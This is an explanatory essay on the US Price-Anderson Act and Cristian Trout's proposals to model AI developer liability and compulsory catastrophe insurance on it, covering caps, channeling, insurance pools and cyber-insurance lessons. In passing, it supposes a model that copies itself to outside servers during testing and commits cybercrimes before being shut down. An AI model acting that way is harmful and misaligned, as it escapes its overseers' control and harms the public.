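# Cristian Trout on the Price-Anderson Act as a Model for AI Liability and Insurance

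## The Price-Anderson Act and Trout's writings on it

The Price-Anderson Act is the United States law that sets who compensates the public after a nuclear accident, how much, and from what funds. Congress passed it in 1957 and has extended it several times, most recently to the end of 2065. Under the Act, the owner of a reactor bears all legal liability for an accident, must carry insurance against it, and must help pay for accidents at other companies' plants, all up to a ceiling. Since 2024, Cristian Trout, who researches insurance and AI policy, has argued that lawmakers should adapt this arrangement for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

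### Why private firms stayed out of nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prevented a private nuclear industry by keeping reactors and their fuel in the hands of the federal government. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under license, but utilities still hesitated. They could estimate the cost of building a plant, but a large release of radioactivity might bring claims worth more than the company. Reactor manufacturers faced suits of the same size. Insurers could offer only limited coverage because they had no record of reactor accidents from which to calculate a premium, and a single accident could cost them more than they were prepared to lose on one customer.

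Lawmakers had two motives for the 1957 law, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, the agency that licenses reactors). They wanted money to be available to the public after an accident, and they wanted to remove a barrier that kept private firms out of the industry. To achieve the second aim, they capped liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the cap was crucial to the start of the industry, and nuclear companies still treat it as a precondition for building any new reactor in the United States.

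The utilities' problem also affected potential victims. A company that could owe far more than it owns is *judgment-proof*. Its victims can win in court and still go unpaid, and it has too little reason to prevent losses that would fall on somebody else. Compulsory insurance provides money to pay claims, but it also creates *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

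The current Act also simplifies lawsuits. Reactor owners must pay all nuclear damages that courts award to the public, even if a supplier was at fault. Lawyers call it *exclusive liability*, or channeling, when one designated party bears all the legal responsibility or all of its cost. After a severe release, owners must also waive most of their legal defenses, which brings them close to *strict liability*, or responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness.

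### What happens after an accident today

Suppose a radioactive release from one large reactor does $4 billion of damage to the public. The owner's primary policy pays first. Each reactor site must have $500 million of this coverage, the most that private insurers will sell. Only one pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes it. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

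The remaining $3.5 billion comes from the whole industry. Every owner of a reactor of 100 megawatts or more owes a *retrospective premium*, a payment due only after an accident at any covered reactor has used up its primary policy. The owners split the excess equally by reactor, and the company that had the accident pays the same per reactor as everyone else. With 95 reactors in the pool, each reactor's share of $3.5 billion is about $37 million. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full amount would take two years. The Congressional Research Service notes that this yearly cap eases the financial strain on owners but may delay payments to victims.

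A worse accident would raise the charge to its maximum, about $158 million per reactor. If a court then finds that the claims may exceed both layers, the owners owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or about $7.9 million more per reactor. In July 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 95 reactors in the pool, made up of 94 operating reactors and the closed Unit 1 at San Onofre in California. These figures give the following limit for a single accident.

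| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary policy for the site | one policy | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Limit on liability | sum of the above | $16.26 billion |

The limit falls by about $166 million each time a reactor leaves the pool. An inflation adjustment every five years, most recently in 2023, raises the charge on the reactors that remain. The pool yields at most about $2.3 billion a year, so the full retrospective premium would take more than six years to collect, and not all of the $16 billion would be available at once. Once payouts pass 15 percent of the available funds, a federal district court must approve a plan for which claims to pay first.

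All of this money is for other people's injury, illness, death and property damage, and for evacuees' living expenses. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC began requiring separate property insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up the owner's own site. Owners must now carry at least $1.06 billion of it per site.

Three Mile Island is also the biggest test of the liability system so far. Private insurers had $140 million of primary cover available. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and the total cost, including legal costs, was about $71 million. No accident since 1957 has exceeded the primary coverage.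 The quick payments of 1979 are therefore good evidence that the insurance layer works, but they don't show how smoothly the owners of 95 reactors would pay $158 million per reactor.

### From federal money to industry money

The original design relied much more on the Treasury. In 1957 Congress set the limit at $560 million. Private insurers could provide $60 million of that, and the federal government agreed to indemnify reactor owners for the other $500 million, covering what they owed to the public. This was a *government backstop*, a public commitment to bear losses above what the private layers cover.

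In 1975 Congress began to shift that burden to the industry. It created the retrospective premium, at first up to $5 million per reactor, and let the federal share shrink as new reactors joined the pool. By late 1982 the pool had 80 large reactors, which could together be charged up to $400 million, and primary insurance had grown to $160 million. These two sums equaled the old $560 million limit, so the federal indemnity for large commercial reactors fell to zero. From then on the limit could rise with the size of the pool. Congress increased the charge per reactor in 1988 and again in 2005, and inflation adjustments have since raised it to today's figure.

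The 2005 law kept the system open to new reactors through 2025. In 2024, Congress extended this by forty years, to December 31, 2065, as part of a general spending act. The NRC's authority to bring newly licensed reactors into the system expires on that date, but reactors already in it keep their coverage for as long as they operate.

Part of the 1957 design still applies to small reactors. The owner of a reactor below 100 megawatts needs only a primary policy, and the federal government pays for damage above that policy until the total reaches $560 million. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors. A single policy of at most $74 million would cover all six, so the government would pay at least $486 million if damage reached the limit. The Department of Energy also indemnifies the contractors who run its nuclear facilities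 for all of their liability, up to $16.6 billion.

### What the law promises above the limit

Large commercial reactors have no such federal layer, and no further payment is automatic once the industry's money runs out. The Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary for full and prompt compensation, which can include appropriating funds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says Congress is "committed to determine whether additional disaster relief is required." According to the Congressional Research Service, any payment above the limit needs congressional approval, and the Act does not specify a source for the money.

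According to the same Congressional Research Service paper, the NRC indemnifies reactor owners against damage awards above the limit. A quick reader could take this to mean that the federal government would pay those awards. Read with the passage on congressional approval, the sentence makes sense as a description of the owners' position. They are protected from claims above the cap, but victims would still have to wait for Congress to vote on further compensation.

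The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved releases from three reactors at once, and according to press accounts, the damage to the public has passed $90 billion. For a similar accident at a single American site, liability would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the industry would owe retrospective premiums for each of the three reactors. That would leave more than $40 billion for Congress to consider. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because reactor owners never face the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that ordinary lawsuits might pay victims later or not at all.

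### Trout's texts and his position

Trout has a master's degree in philosophy from the University of British Columbia and was a Winter Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He is now a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up.

Trout first used the nuclear precedent in two short papers for a 2024 workshop on generative AI and law, both of which he revised in July 2025. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) covers disasters that insurers could still cover. Trout proposes that frontier AI developers bear strict, exclusive and capped liability for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences (CAIOs), events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and that the law require developers to insure against that liability. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) covers losses too large for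 any insurer, including human extinction. To make developers pay for these risks in advance, Trout proposes a compulsory government program with fees based on each developer's estimated risk.

In the December 2025 article *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sets out the conditions under which insurers make their customers safer than liability alone would, even though insurance encourages carelessness. He then applies these conditions to frontier AI and concludes that the law should require a few leading developers to carry large amounts of insurance against specific catastrophes. He would prefer the insurer to be a *mutual*, which its policyholders own, but would accept a *joint underwriting association*, a pool in which several insurers together cover a risk that the ordinary market will not. He would forbid developers to meet the requirement through a *pure captive*,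 a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

An appendix to that article recounts the nuclear history but gets one date wrong. Trout says the government first offered licenses for commercial nuclear plants in 1946, and that utilities refused to enter the market because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The 1946 law kept reactors in government hands, and private companies couldn't apply for licenses until the 1954 law. The standoff before the Price-Anderson Act therefore lasted three years rather than eleven. The error doesn't affect his main point, that a lack of insurance held the utilities back. For large reactors, his description of the Act as a government backstop for excess losses fits the years before 1982 much better than it fits today.

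In January 2026, Trout addressed a policy audience in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff had argued that liability insurers were unlikely to price AI coverage in ways that make developers safer. Trout replies that insurers can do so if governments steer the market. He cites the Price-Anderson Act as a case where public backing gave private firms the confidence to take on more risk.

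In the July 2026 report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) examine what it would take for insurers to offer policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. For the largest catastrophes, they suggest purpose-built institutions, perhaps a mutual for frontier developers and government backstops. The report has 37 authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Only Trout, as corresponding author, answers for every claim. The others contributed to or reviewed one or more sections, and their authorship does not imply their employers' endorsement.

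*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, which Trout wrote with AIUC founders Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, appeared in the legal outlet Lawfare in September 2026. It addresses who should manage frontier AI's risks and proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review incidents among its members and pool their safety research. Trout is also considering a project on a federal backstop for AI disasters costing more than roughly $10 billion. On his page, *Cristian Trout*, at MATS, a research training program where he mentors, he warns that a badly designed backstop would "simply be a subsidy for AI companies."

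Trout's employer, AIUC, develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need to price AI risk, so a law requiring AI developers to buy insurance would probably increase demand for its work. Trout discloses this connection. He states that he finished the research behind the December 2025 article before he joined AIUC and that the company did not fund it. The funding came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. The biography under an undated op-ed by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describes him as consulting for AIUC, and his disclosures do not make clear whether that work overlapped with the research. He wrote the July and September 2026 texts as an AIUC fellow, with the company's founders among his co-authors.

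## Strict, exclusive and capped liability for AI developers

Someone harmed by an AI system in the United States must usually prove that a particular company was careless. Trout proposes strict, exclusive and capped liability, which would remove that burden after a Critical AI Occurrence.

Everyday harms would stay under ordinary law. In the December 2025 article, Trout describes the scheme's scope as a narrow set of catastrophic accidents whose victims are not the developer's customers. Competition already gives a developer some reason to protect customers, who can refuse to buy an unsafe product, but bystanders can't apply that pressure. One of his examples of a covered accident is a model that, during testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. He classes a coding agent that plants a bug in its buyer's platform as a product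 accident, which would fall outside the scheme.

Trout has not fully defined a CAIO. He lists criteria that a definition might include: a sum of money, particular technical failures, types of threat (such as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons), and the people or things harmed, such as critical infrastructure. A monetary threshold would cover a software fault that grounded airlines for a week, while a list of weapons threats would exclude that fault but could cover a nearly successful attempt to make a pathogen. The amount is also undecided. In his 2025 article, Trout counts accidents above $100 million as large, while Trout and colleagues use "societal-scale" for direct losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

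### When the special rules would begin

In nuclear law, the near-strict liability described earlier applies only after an *extraordinary nuclear occurrence*. For an event to qualify, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find that it released a substantial amount of radiation or radioactive material offsite and that the release has caused, or probably will cause, substantial offsite damage. The Commission's regulations set numerical thresholds for both findings.

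| | Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Critical AI Occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Substantial release beyond the site, for example a whole-body dose above 20 rem | Possibly a listed technical failure or type of threat |
| Damage | Substantial, for example $5 million in total | Catastrophic, with no figure yet |
| Near misses | Do not count | Count if catastrophe "easily could have" followed |
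| Who decides | The Commission, and no court may review its finding | Not specified |
| Defenses the defendant loses | Its own lack of fault, the claimant's conduct, charitable or governmental immunity, and some time limits on suing | Most defenses about the developer's fault or the claimant's conduct |
| Defenses it keeps | The claimant failed to limit the damage or wrongfully caused the accident | The same two |

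In April 1980 the Commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. It estimated that nobody at the site boundary could have received as much as 100 millirem, one two-hundredth of the whole-body threshold. The utility and its suppliers therefore kept their defenses, and a federal appeals court later required plaintiffs to prove that the releases had exceeded federal limits. The accident cost the insurers roughly $71 million, of which Arceneaux and colleagues count only $42 million as compensation and the other $29 million as expenses.

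The words "easily could have" would cover a comparable AI accident, one that narrowly avoided catastrophe and did modest harm. The people it hurt could then recover damages without proving carelessness. But this wider trigger would be harder to apply, because someone would have to judge how close an AI system came to causing a catastrophe, whereas the Commission could compare an estimated dose with a number.

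### Why the developer, and why without proof of fault

Economists who study law often favor placing liability on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Trout draws on work by Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz, among others, which finds that this party tends to be the AI developer. The business operating a system can do less to prevent harm when the system is more autonomous, or when the developer knows more about it than the operator does. Both conditions apply to frontier models. Trout also argues that holding developers liable is fair because they impose far more risk on the public than the public imposes on them.

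In 2025 Trout no longer argued the point and wrote that scholars appeared to be converging on it, with a range of caveats. Those caveats could determine the outcome of some cases. For example, a utility that gives an agent control of a power grid and removes the human checks may well have been the party that could have prevented a blackout most cheaply. Scholars have also worried that heavier liability could slow the adoption of safer technology, though they are unsure how serious the effect would be.

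The case for dropping proof of fault is that a developer that fears a negligence claim can make carelessness harder to prove instead of preventing accidents. Trout draws this warning from cyber insurance. After some breaches, insurers have supplied lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This lowers the company's legal risk, but the company learns less about how to prevent the next breach. Strict liability makes this tactic less useful because carelessness no longer decides the case. A claimant must still show that the system caused the harm, though, and a developer could try to bury evidence about that.

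Negligence liability would also work badly with the single specialized insurer that Trout hopes to see. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would want each of them to meet the usual standard, but it could lose money if that standard rose, because more of its customers would fall short. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for the harm whether or not the developer had met the standard, so it would gain from better methods.

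Trout cites workers' compensation as evidence that the change can save lives. In the 1910s, American law began to make employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. He credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers for the decline. But machinery, unions and labor law were also changing over those decades, so we can't tell from the decline alone how much no-fault liability contributed.

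### One defendant or one fund

"Exclusive" liability can mean two things, and in 2024 Trout did not choose between them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, victims can sue the manufacturer or a contractor as well as the reactor owner. After Three Mile Island, for example, plaintiffs sued both the utility and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. If victims win, the owner's insurance and the industry pool still pay, because the owner's cover extends to anyone who may be liable. This is called *economic channeling*. Most other countries with nuclear power use *legal channeling*, which bars suits against anyone except the operator.

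In July 2026, Trout and colleagues defined exclusive liability in the legal sense, meaning that a statute would shield other firms in the supply chain from victims' lawsuits. They add that the designated party could generally still recover money from those firms. For example, a developer that had compensated victims could seek repayment from a business that had switched off the model's safeguards.

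Trout gives as one reason for exclusive liability that it lets insurers concentrate their capacity on a single company, and expects this to lower premiums. Suppose, for illustration, that insurers are willing to lose $2 billion on one AI disaster. If victims could sue the developer, its cloud provider, the business using the model and a software contractor, all four would want policies. The insurers might have to pay on every policy at once, so they could offer each company only $500 million. If only the developer could be liable, they could offer it the full $2 billion.

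The Act provides this benefit because the owner's policy also covers suppliers. The 2026 definition provides only part of it. If a developer can demand reimbursement from the business that used its model, that business still needs insurance against the demand, and the companies will still argue over who was to blame, though victims might have been paid by then. Lawmakers could also bar reimbursement claims, but then a careless user of the model might pay nothing.

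Channeling could also protect insurers. An insurer that gives serious safety advice can be sued if the advice fails, and legal scholars have noted that this risk discourages insurers from giving it.

### What the cap would change

To illustrate the judgment-proof problem, suppose a firm with $50 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is 1 percent of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion.

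Suppose a safety program costing $0.6 billion a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would spare the public $1 billion a year in expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it would save the firm only $0.25 billion a year, so a firm that looked only at its own finances would not buy it.

In response to the charge that a liability cap encourages carelessness, Trout proposes setting the cap well above what AI developers could pay and requiring them to carry insurance, so that more money would be available for claims than under unlimited liability. A $200 billion cap, for example, would take nothing from the victims of a developer that could pay at most $50 billion. Without a cap, he argues, premiums would be prohibitive and the public would lose some of AI's benefits. His example of $200 billion is about twelve times the Price-Anderson Act's current limit for a single-reactor accident.

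The answer works less well for the richest developers. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If one of them could pay $400 billion and caused $400 billion of harm, a $200 billion cap would halve what it owed. People who call the nuclear cap a subsidy would have a fair case here too.

Trout's own research makes this problem harder to set aside, because his defense of the cap depends on developers being unable to pay more than the cap allows. He tested whether a sudden $20 billion liability, about the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company, would leave developers unable to pay. It plausibly would for many start-ups, but almost certainly not for the four giants. He concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay was not the industry's main source of carelessness,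 and gave more weight to the race for market share and to overconfidence. For the $50 billion firm, even $20 billion of insurance on top of its assets would leave $130 billion of the harm unpaid unless other companies or the government contributed.

Trout also claims that a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, only make them do less. He thinks safety spending against rare disasters is *inelastic*, meaning that past some point it hardly responds to higher potential damages. He offers no measurement for this, and when he repeated the argument in 2025 he replaced the figure with "a certain damage level". The $200 billion is best read as a guess about the order of magnitude. It is similar to the cost of the Fukushima disaster, which Arceneaux and colleagues put at more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars, but he does not derive it from there.

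Even if the guess is right, a higher cap might be useful. In 2025, Trout argued that competition plausibly pushes developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society, and that insurance premiums could slow them down. On that view, "doing less" is partly a benefit. Some disasters would also cause losses far above the suggested cap. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone, at least fifty times the cap.

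### Defining an AI incident and tracing its cause

A cap applies to one event, so the law must define what counts as one event. If a flaw in one model causes failures at a thousand companies over six months, a court could treat them as one occurrence with one cap or as a thousand occurrences, each with its own cap. This could arise in practice because three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments of the large models on which other AI products run. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to write durable definitions into their contracts and to consider specifying what links separate losses into a single event. A liability statute would also need to settle these definitions.

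Trout's proposal limits the difficulty by covering only a few developers and specific catastrophes that lawmakers name. Borderline cases would remain, particularly when someone deliberately misuses a model. He says insurance can reduce accidents but not deliberate attacks by the insured company itself. If a terrorist uses a model to build a biological weapon, the terrorist commits the crime and the developer has, at most, failed to prevent it. The statute would have to specify whether the developer is liable in such cases.

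Even under strict liability, plaintiffs must prove causation. Radiation comes from a known site and instruments can detect it, but about 2,000 people who blamed Three Mile Island for their illnesses still lost in court, largely because they could not show that they had received enough radiation. Causation may be harder to prove for AI, because harm may arise when many agents built by different companies react to one another. Trout concedes in a footnote that courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for various harms of this kind without significant changes to the law.

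Better records would help establish responsibility in simpler cases. Trout and colleagues want technical standards to require agents to log the data investigators need, and governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. Investigators may also need access to the model itself, which raises trade-secret and security concerns for its developer. These measures don't settle how to divide responsibility when several systems each behaved acceptably on their own but caused damage in combination. The nuclear precedent offers little help with this problem because it is obvious which plant a reactor accident came from.

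### The American debate in autumn 2026

By October 2026, the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that this could lead to conflicts over who would pay. Exclusive liability would settle that question in advance by making the developer pay.

Later that month, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil co-wrote the July 2026 report with Trout, but he would expand punitive damages, while Trout wants to cap liability.

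Other proposals would protect developers through a *safe harbor*, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers conditional protection from civil suits when licensed professionals use their tools. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would instead let people sue over AI systems as defective products. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a federal center would test models before release but could not block them. The framework would use liability for severe harms as a backstop, with no blanket safe harbor. The institute calls liability the "hardest piece to pin down."

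Trout and colleagues favor clearer liability statutes but oppose giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for a safety certificate. Trout's own plan would protect other firms in the supply chain from liability, and the developer from liability above the cap. The developer would still be liable for all damages up to the cap, whether or not it had followed the rules.

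## Compulsory insurance and insurers as private regulators

Trout expects the insurance that would accompany his liability cap to encourage safety as well as provide money for victims. An insurer with its own capital at stake would have reason to inspect developers, set safety conditions and charge riskier developers more.

### Four reasons for a mandate

In 2024 Trout gave four reasons for making the insurance compulsory. One is that developers are partly judgment-proof, like the $50 billion firm in the earlier example. Some damages would be more than they could ever pay, but they would owe a premium every year, whether or not there was a disaster.

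Another reason is the *winner's curse*. In auctions where bidders can only guess what an oil field is worth, the highest bid usually comes from whoever overestimated it most. Trout thinks something similar happens in AI. Companies can only guess how dangerous their models are, and the most successful one is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Liability does little to correct this mistake, because a company that thinks a disaster is nearly impossible doesn't expect to pay for one. With insurance, the company has to pay a premium now, whatever it believes about the risk, and an outsider sets the amount.

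A mandate also prevents *adverse selection*. If insurance is voluntary, companies that know they are risky are the most eager to buy it. Insurers raise prices to cover the claims, safer companies drop out, and prices rise again. Requiring every company to buy insurance keeps the safer ones in the pool and spreads the cost.

Trout's last reason is that insurers can make their customers safer. He accepts that they often don't, because an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, and customers who dislike strict rules can switch to another insurer. But he argues that these obstacles would disappear for catastrophic AI risk. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough coverage, so there would be little competition, and the law would require developers to buy the policy. He does not claim this would replace regulation, though he thinks insurers might currently do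 the job better than public agencies could.

### American Nuclear Insurers

The main precedent for this last reason is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that writes every reactor owner's primary policy. When insurers formed the pool in 1956, it offered $60 million of coverage, while no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. ANI handles the claims, but its member companies (23 in 2019) provide the money. Each member takes a fixed share of every risk and is not responsible if another member fails to pay.

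Trout writes that the government had to "strong-arm" insurers into covering nuclear power. But Arceneaux and colleagues, in a chapter that draws heavily on material from ANI, write that Congress encouraged insurers to find a way to cover reactors, that the insurers chose pooling, and that membership is voluntary. The insurers formed the pool the year before the Price-Anderson Act passed. Nuclear power is therefore a poor example of lawmakers forcing unwilling insurers to take on a risk, which Trout's plan for AI might require.

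ANI employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants. One of them, Seth Breitmaier, said on *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, that the inspections are meant to make claims less likely and to make sure ANI can defend any that arise. Inspectors look at fire protection, emergency response, and how the site monitors its groundwater and radioactive releases. Good monitoring can catch a leak early and help defeat a lawsuit. Breitmaier added that ANI does not "rubber-stamp" new policies. This gives ANI power over reactor owners, because a large commercial reactor can't run without financial protection and every owner now gets its primary cover from ANI.

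Lesser problems can affect the price. After inspections, ANI gives each site an *Engineering Rating Factor*, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. Trout reports that the factor correlates with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. He takes this as evidence that insurers can tell safer plants from riskier ones.

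But the ratings aren't independent. Arceneaux and colleagues list "regulatory performance" among the factors ANI considers when setting premiums. Breitmaier says that when ANI judges whether a new operator is ready, it looks first at the Commission's evaluation and then at INPO's, if there is one. Some of the correlation may come from ANI reading the other two bodies' findings.

The premium also gives an individual owner only a weak reason to take more care. In 2019 the average premium at a one-reactor site was $987,000, so even a 50 percent surcharge would have cost less than $500,000 a year. The reactor's size and location usually affect the premium most, and an owner can't change either by operating the plant better. ANI puts about 75 percent of each premium into a reserve fund and returns part of it ten years later, depending on claims across the whole industry. Because one plant's accident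 can shrink every owner's refund, owners have a reason to care about each other's safety, but the refund does little to reward the most careful owner.

### What the premiums implied about accidents

Trout's most striking evidence that insurers can price an unfamiliar catastrophe is a 1981 study in which P. L. Chernick and colleagues used nuclear premiums to infer the accident rate that insurers seemed to expect. The rate was about one serious accident, meaning damage to a reactor's core, every 400 reactor-years. In 1975, the Rasmussen Report, a government-commissioned safety study, had put it at one every 20,000 reactor-years. According to Trout, a 1992 analysis of historical accident data showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. He calls the gap "two orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100, but it is actually a factor of 50.

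Inferring an accident rate from a premium requires assumptions about what the premium pays for. Suppose an insurer charges $400,000 a year for $160 million of coverage, and any serious accident would use up the whole policy. The insurer breaks even with one accident every 400 years. If half the premium pays for staff, lawyers and a margin for uncertainty, the same price implies one accident every 800 years. Trout does not say how the 1981 study dealt with these other costs, but he noted in his 2024 paper that insurers charge extra when they are unsure of a risk.

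ANI's 2019 premium of $987,000 bought $450 million of coverage, or 456 times the premium. On the simplest reading, that price implies one serious accident every 456 years at a one-reactor site, which is close to the 1981 figure. But the Commission estimates about 0.005 core damage accidents a year across the whole country, or one in roughly 19,000 reactor-years. The American record since 1981 also looks much better than one accident in 400 reactor-years. The industry's pool has had at least 80 large reactors since late 1982, so at that rate there should have been about eight serious accidents by 2025, but there have been none.

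Probably reactors became much safer with little effect on premiums, and the premiums also always paid for a lot besides expected accidents. Through 2018, ANI's expenses for investigating and defending claims were about $371 million, nearly two and a half times what it had paid to claimants. Arceneaux and colleagues say that premiums rest mainly on "underwriting judgment", because there have been too few accidents for statistics. If Trout's account of the 1992 analysis is right, the insurers of the 1970s were wise to be more pessimistic than the government. But insurers who were simply nervous about a new technology would also have charged a high price, whether or not they understood reactors.

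Policy limits also made ANI's job easier. Its loss on a primary policy is the same whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $90 billion, so it doesn't need to know how bad the worst accident could be. Trout acknowledges that limits protect insurers from a true catastrophe and that ANI has not substantially raised its maximum since 1957, after inflation. The maximum fell from $546 million in 1957 to $450 million in 2019, both in 2019 dollars. Trout considers the share of risk that ANI's members keep, rather than pass to other insurers, a better sign of confidence. That share rose from 31 percent in the late 1990s to 66 percent in 2019.

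### Two ways to write the mandate

The 2024 paper includes little about what a compulsory policy should contain. In his December 2025 article, Trout compares a bad design with a better one.

| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and the businesses that deploy their systems | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small and frequent product accidents | Specific catastrophes that lawmakers name |
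| Size of policy | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for threats such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure |
| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including a pure captive | Only insurers with high financial ratings, and no pure captives |

Trout thinks the broad version would do very little. Insurers would compete for the new customers, and some would underprice their policies to win market share and collect claims data. Most would wait for losses to come in instead of studying the risk beforehand. They would also exclude catastrophes from coverage if the law let them.

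The largest developers would not need these insurers, because they could use pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Google and Microsoft already do this for other risks. Because the company owns it, a captive is unlikely to challenge overconfident managers or slow them down in a race with competitors. It also has no reason to pay for safety research that would benefit the whole industry. Trout adds that if the largest developers insured themselves, smaller ones might not find coverage.

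Under the narrow version, the insurer would have only a few customers and could lose billions on any of them. Waiting for losses would be too expensive, so the insurer would have to work out in advance how a disaster could happen. Trout would also require it to have a strong financial strength rating, such as an A from AM Best, which should make it less likely to give in if developers pressed for cheap premiums.

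Finding an insurer to sell the policy would be difficult. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few specialist companies might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic coverage, for 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit a year. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At those rates, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, and a $2 billion policy, if anyone sold one, $120 million to $200 million. Trout thinks the major developers could afford high premiums.

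These estimates are informal, but they are far higher than the nuclear premium, which was about 0.2 percent of the limit in 2019. If the AI rates reflected expected losses alone, they would imply one policy-exhausting disaster per developer every 10 to 17 years. It seems more likely that the insurers don't know the odds and would charge heavily for that uncertainty.

Since the market would not supply $2 billion in coverage, Trout's mandate depends on creating a new insurer, either a mutual or a joint underwriting association. That coverage would still be only 1 percent of the $200 billion he once suggested as a liability cap. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would have good reason to prevent disasters, but no financial reason to care whether one cost $3 billion or $200 billion.

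### The warning from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that people once had the same hopes for insurance against hacking. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The idea was that insurers would use claims to learn which security measures worked, and give discounts to companies that adopted them.

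The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers mostly didn't offer discounts for better security. Companies hid many incidents, and hackers changed their methods, so past losses were little help in predicting future ones. Insurers also struggled to check a customer's security. They sent long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up basing prices on a company's revenue and industry, so improving its security didn't lower what it paid.

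Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance, because AI systems are even harder to assess and there is little data on the harm they cause. One fault in a widely used model could also produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Cyber insurers responded to a similar danger by excluding some catastrophes and limiting how much coverage they sold.

Trout concedes that pricing each developer's technology will be hard, but replies mainly that crude prices would still be useful. If premiums rise with the size of a company's operations, a developer that deploys its models more widely pays more, even if the insurer can't tell how safe the models are. This would discourage companies from expanding too fast. Trout recognizes that it would not reward the safer of two equally large developers. Size may also be a poor guide to some of the accidents he most wants to cover,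 because a model that escapes during testing could cause a disaster before it has any customers.

He also points out that insurers can refuse to cover a company until it adopts certain protections. In his January 2026 article, he adds that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on questionnaires. He also says that insurers can test AI models cheaply by trying to make them misbehave, whereas they can't test a nuclear reactor by causing a meltdown.

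The two sides also disagree about the history of cyber insurance. Trout thinks insurers got the overall price about right. In 2017, the year of the major WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid out only about 32 percent of their premiums. He attributes the jump in losses in 2020 and 2021 to the sudden shift to working from home during the pandemic. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers failed to predict a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. If the surge began in 2019, the pandemic can't fully explain it.

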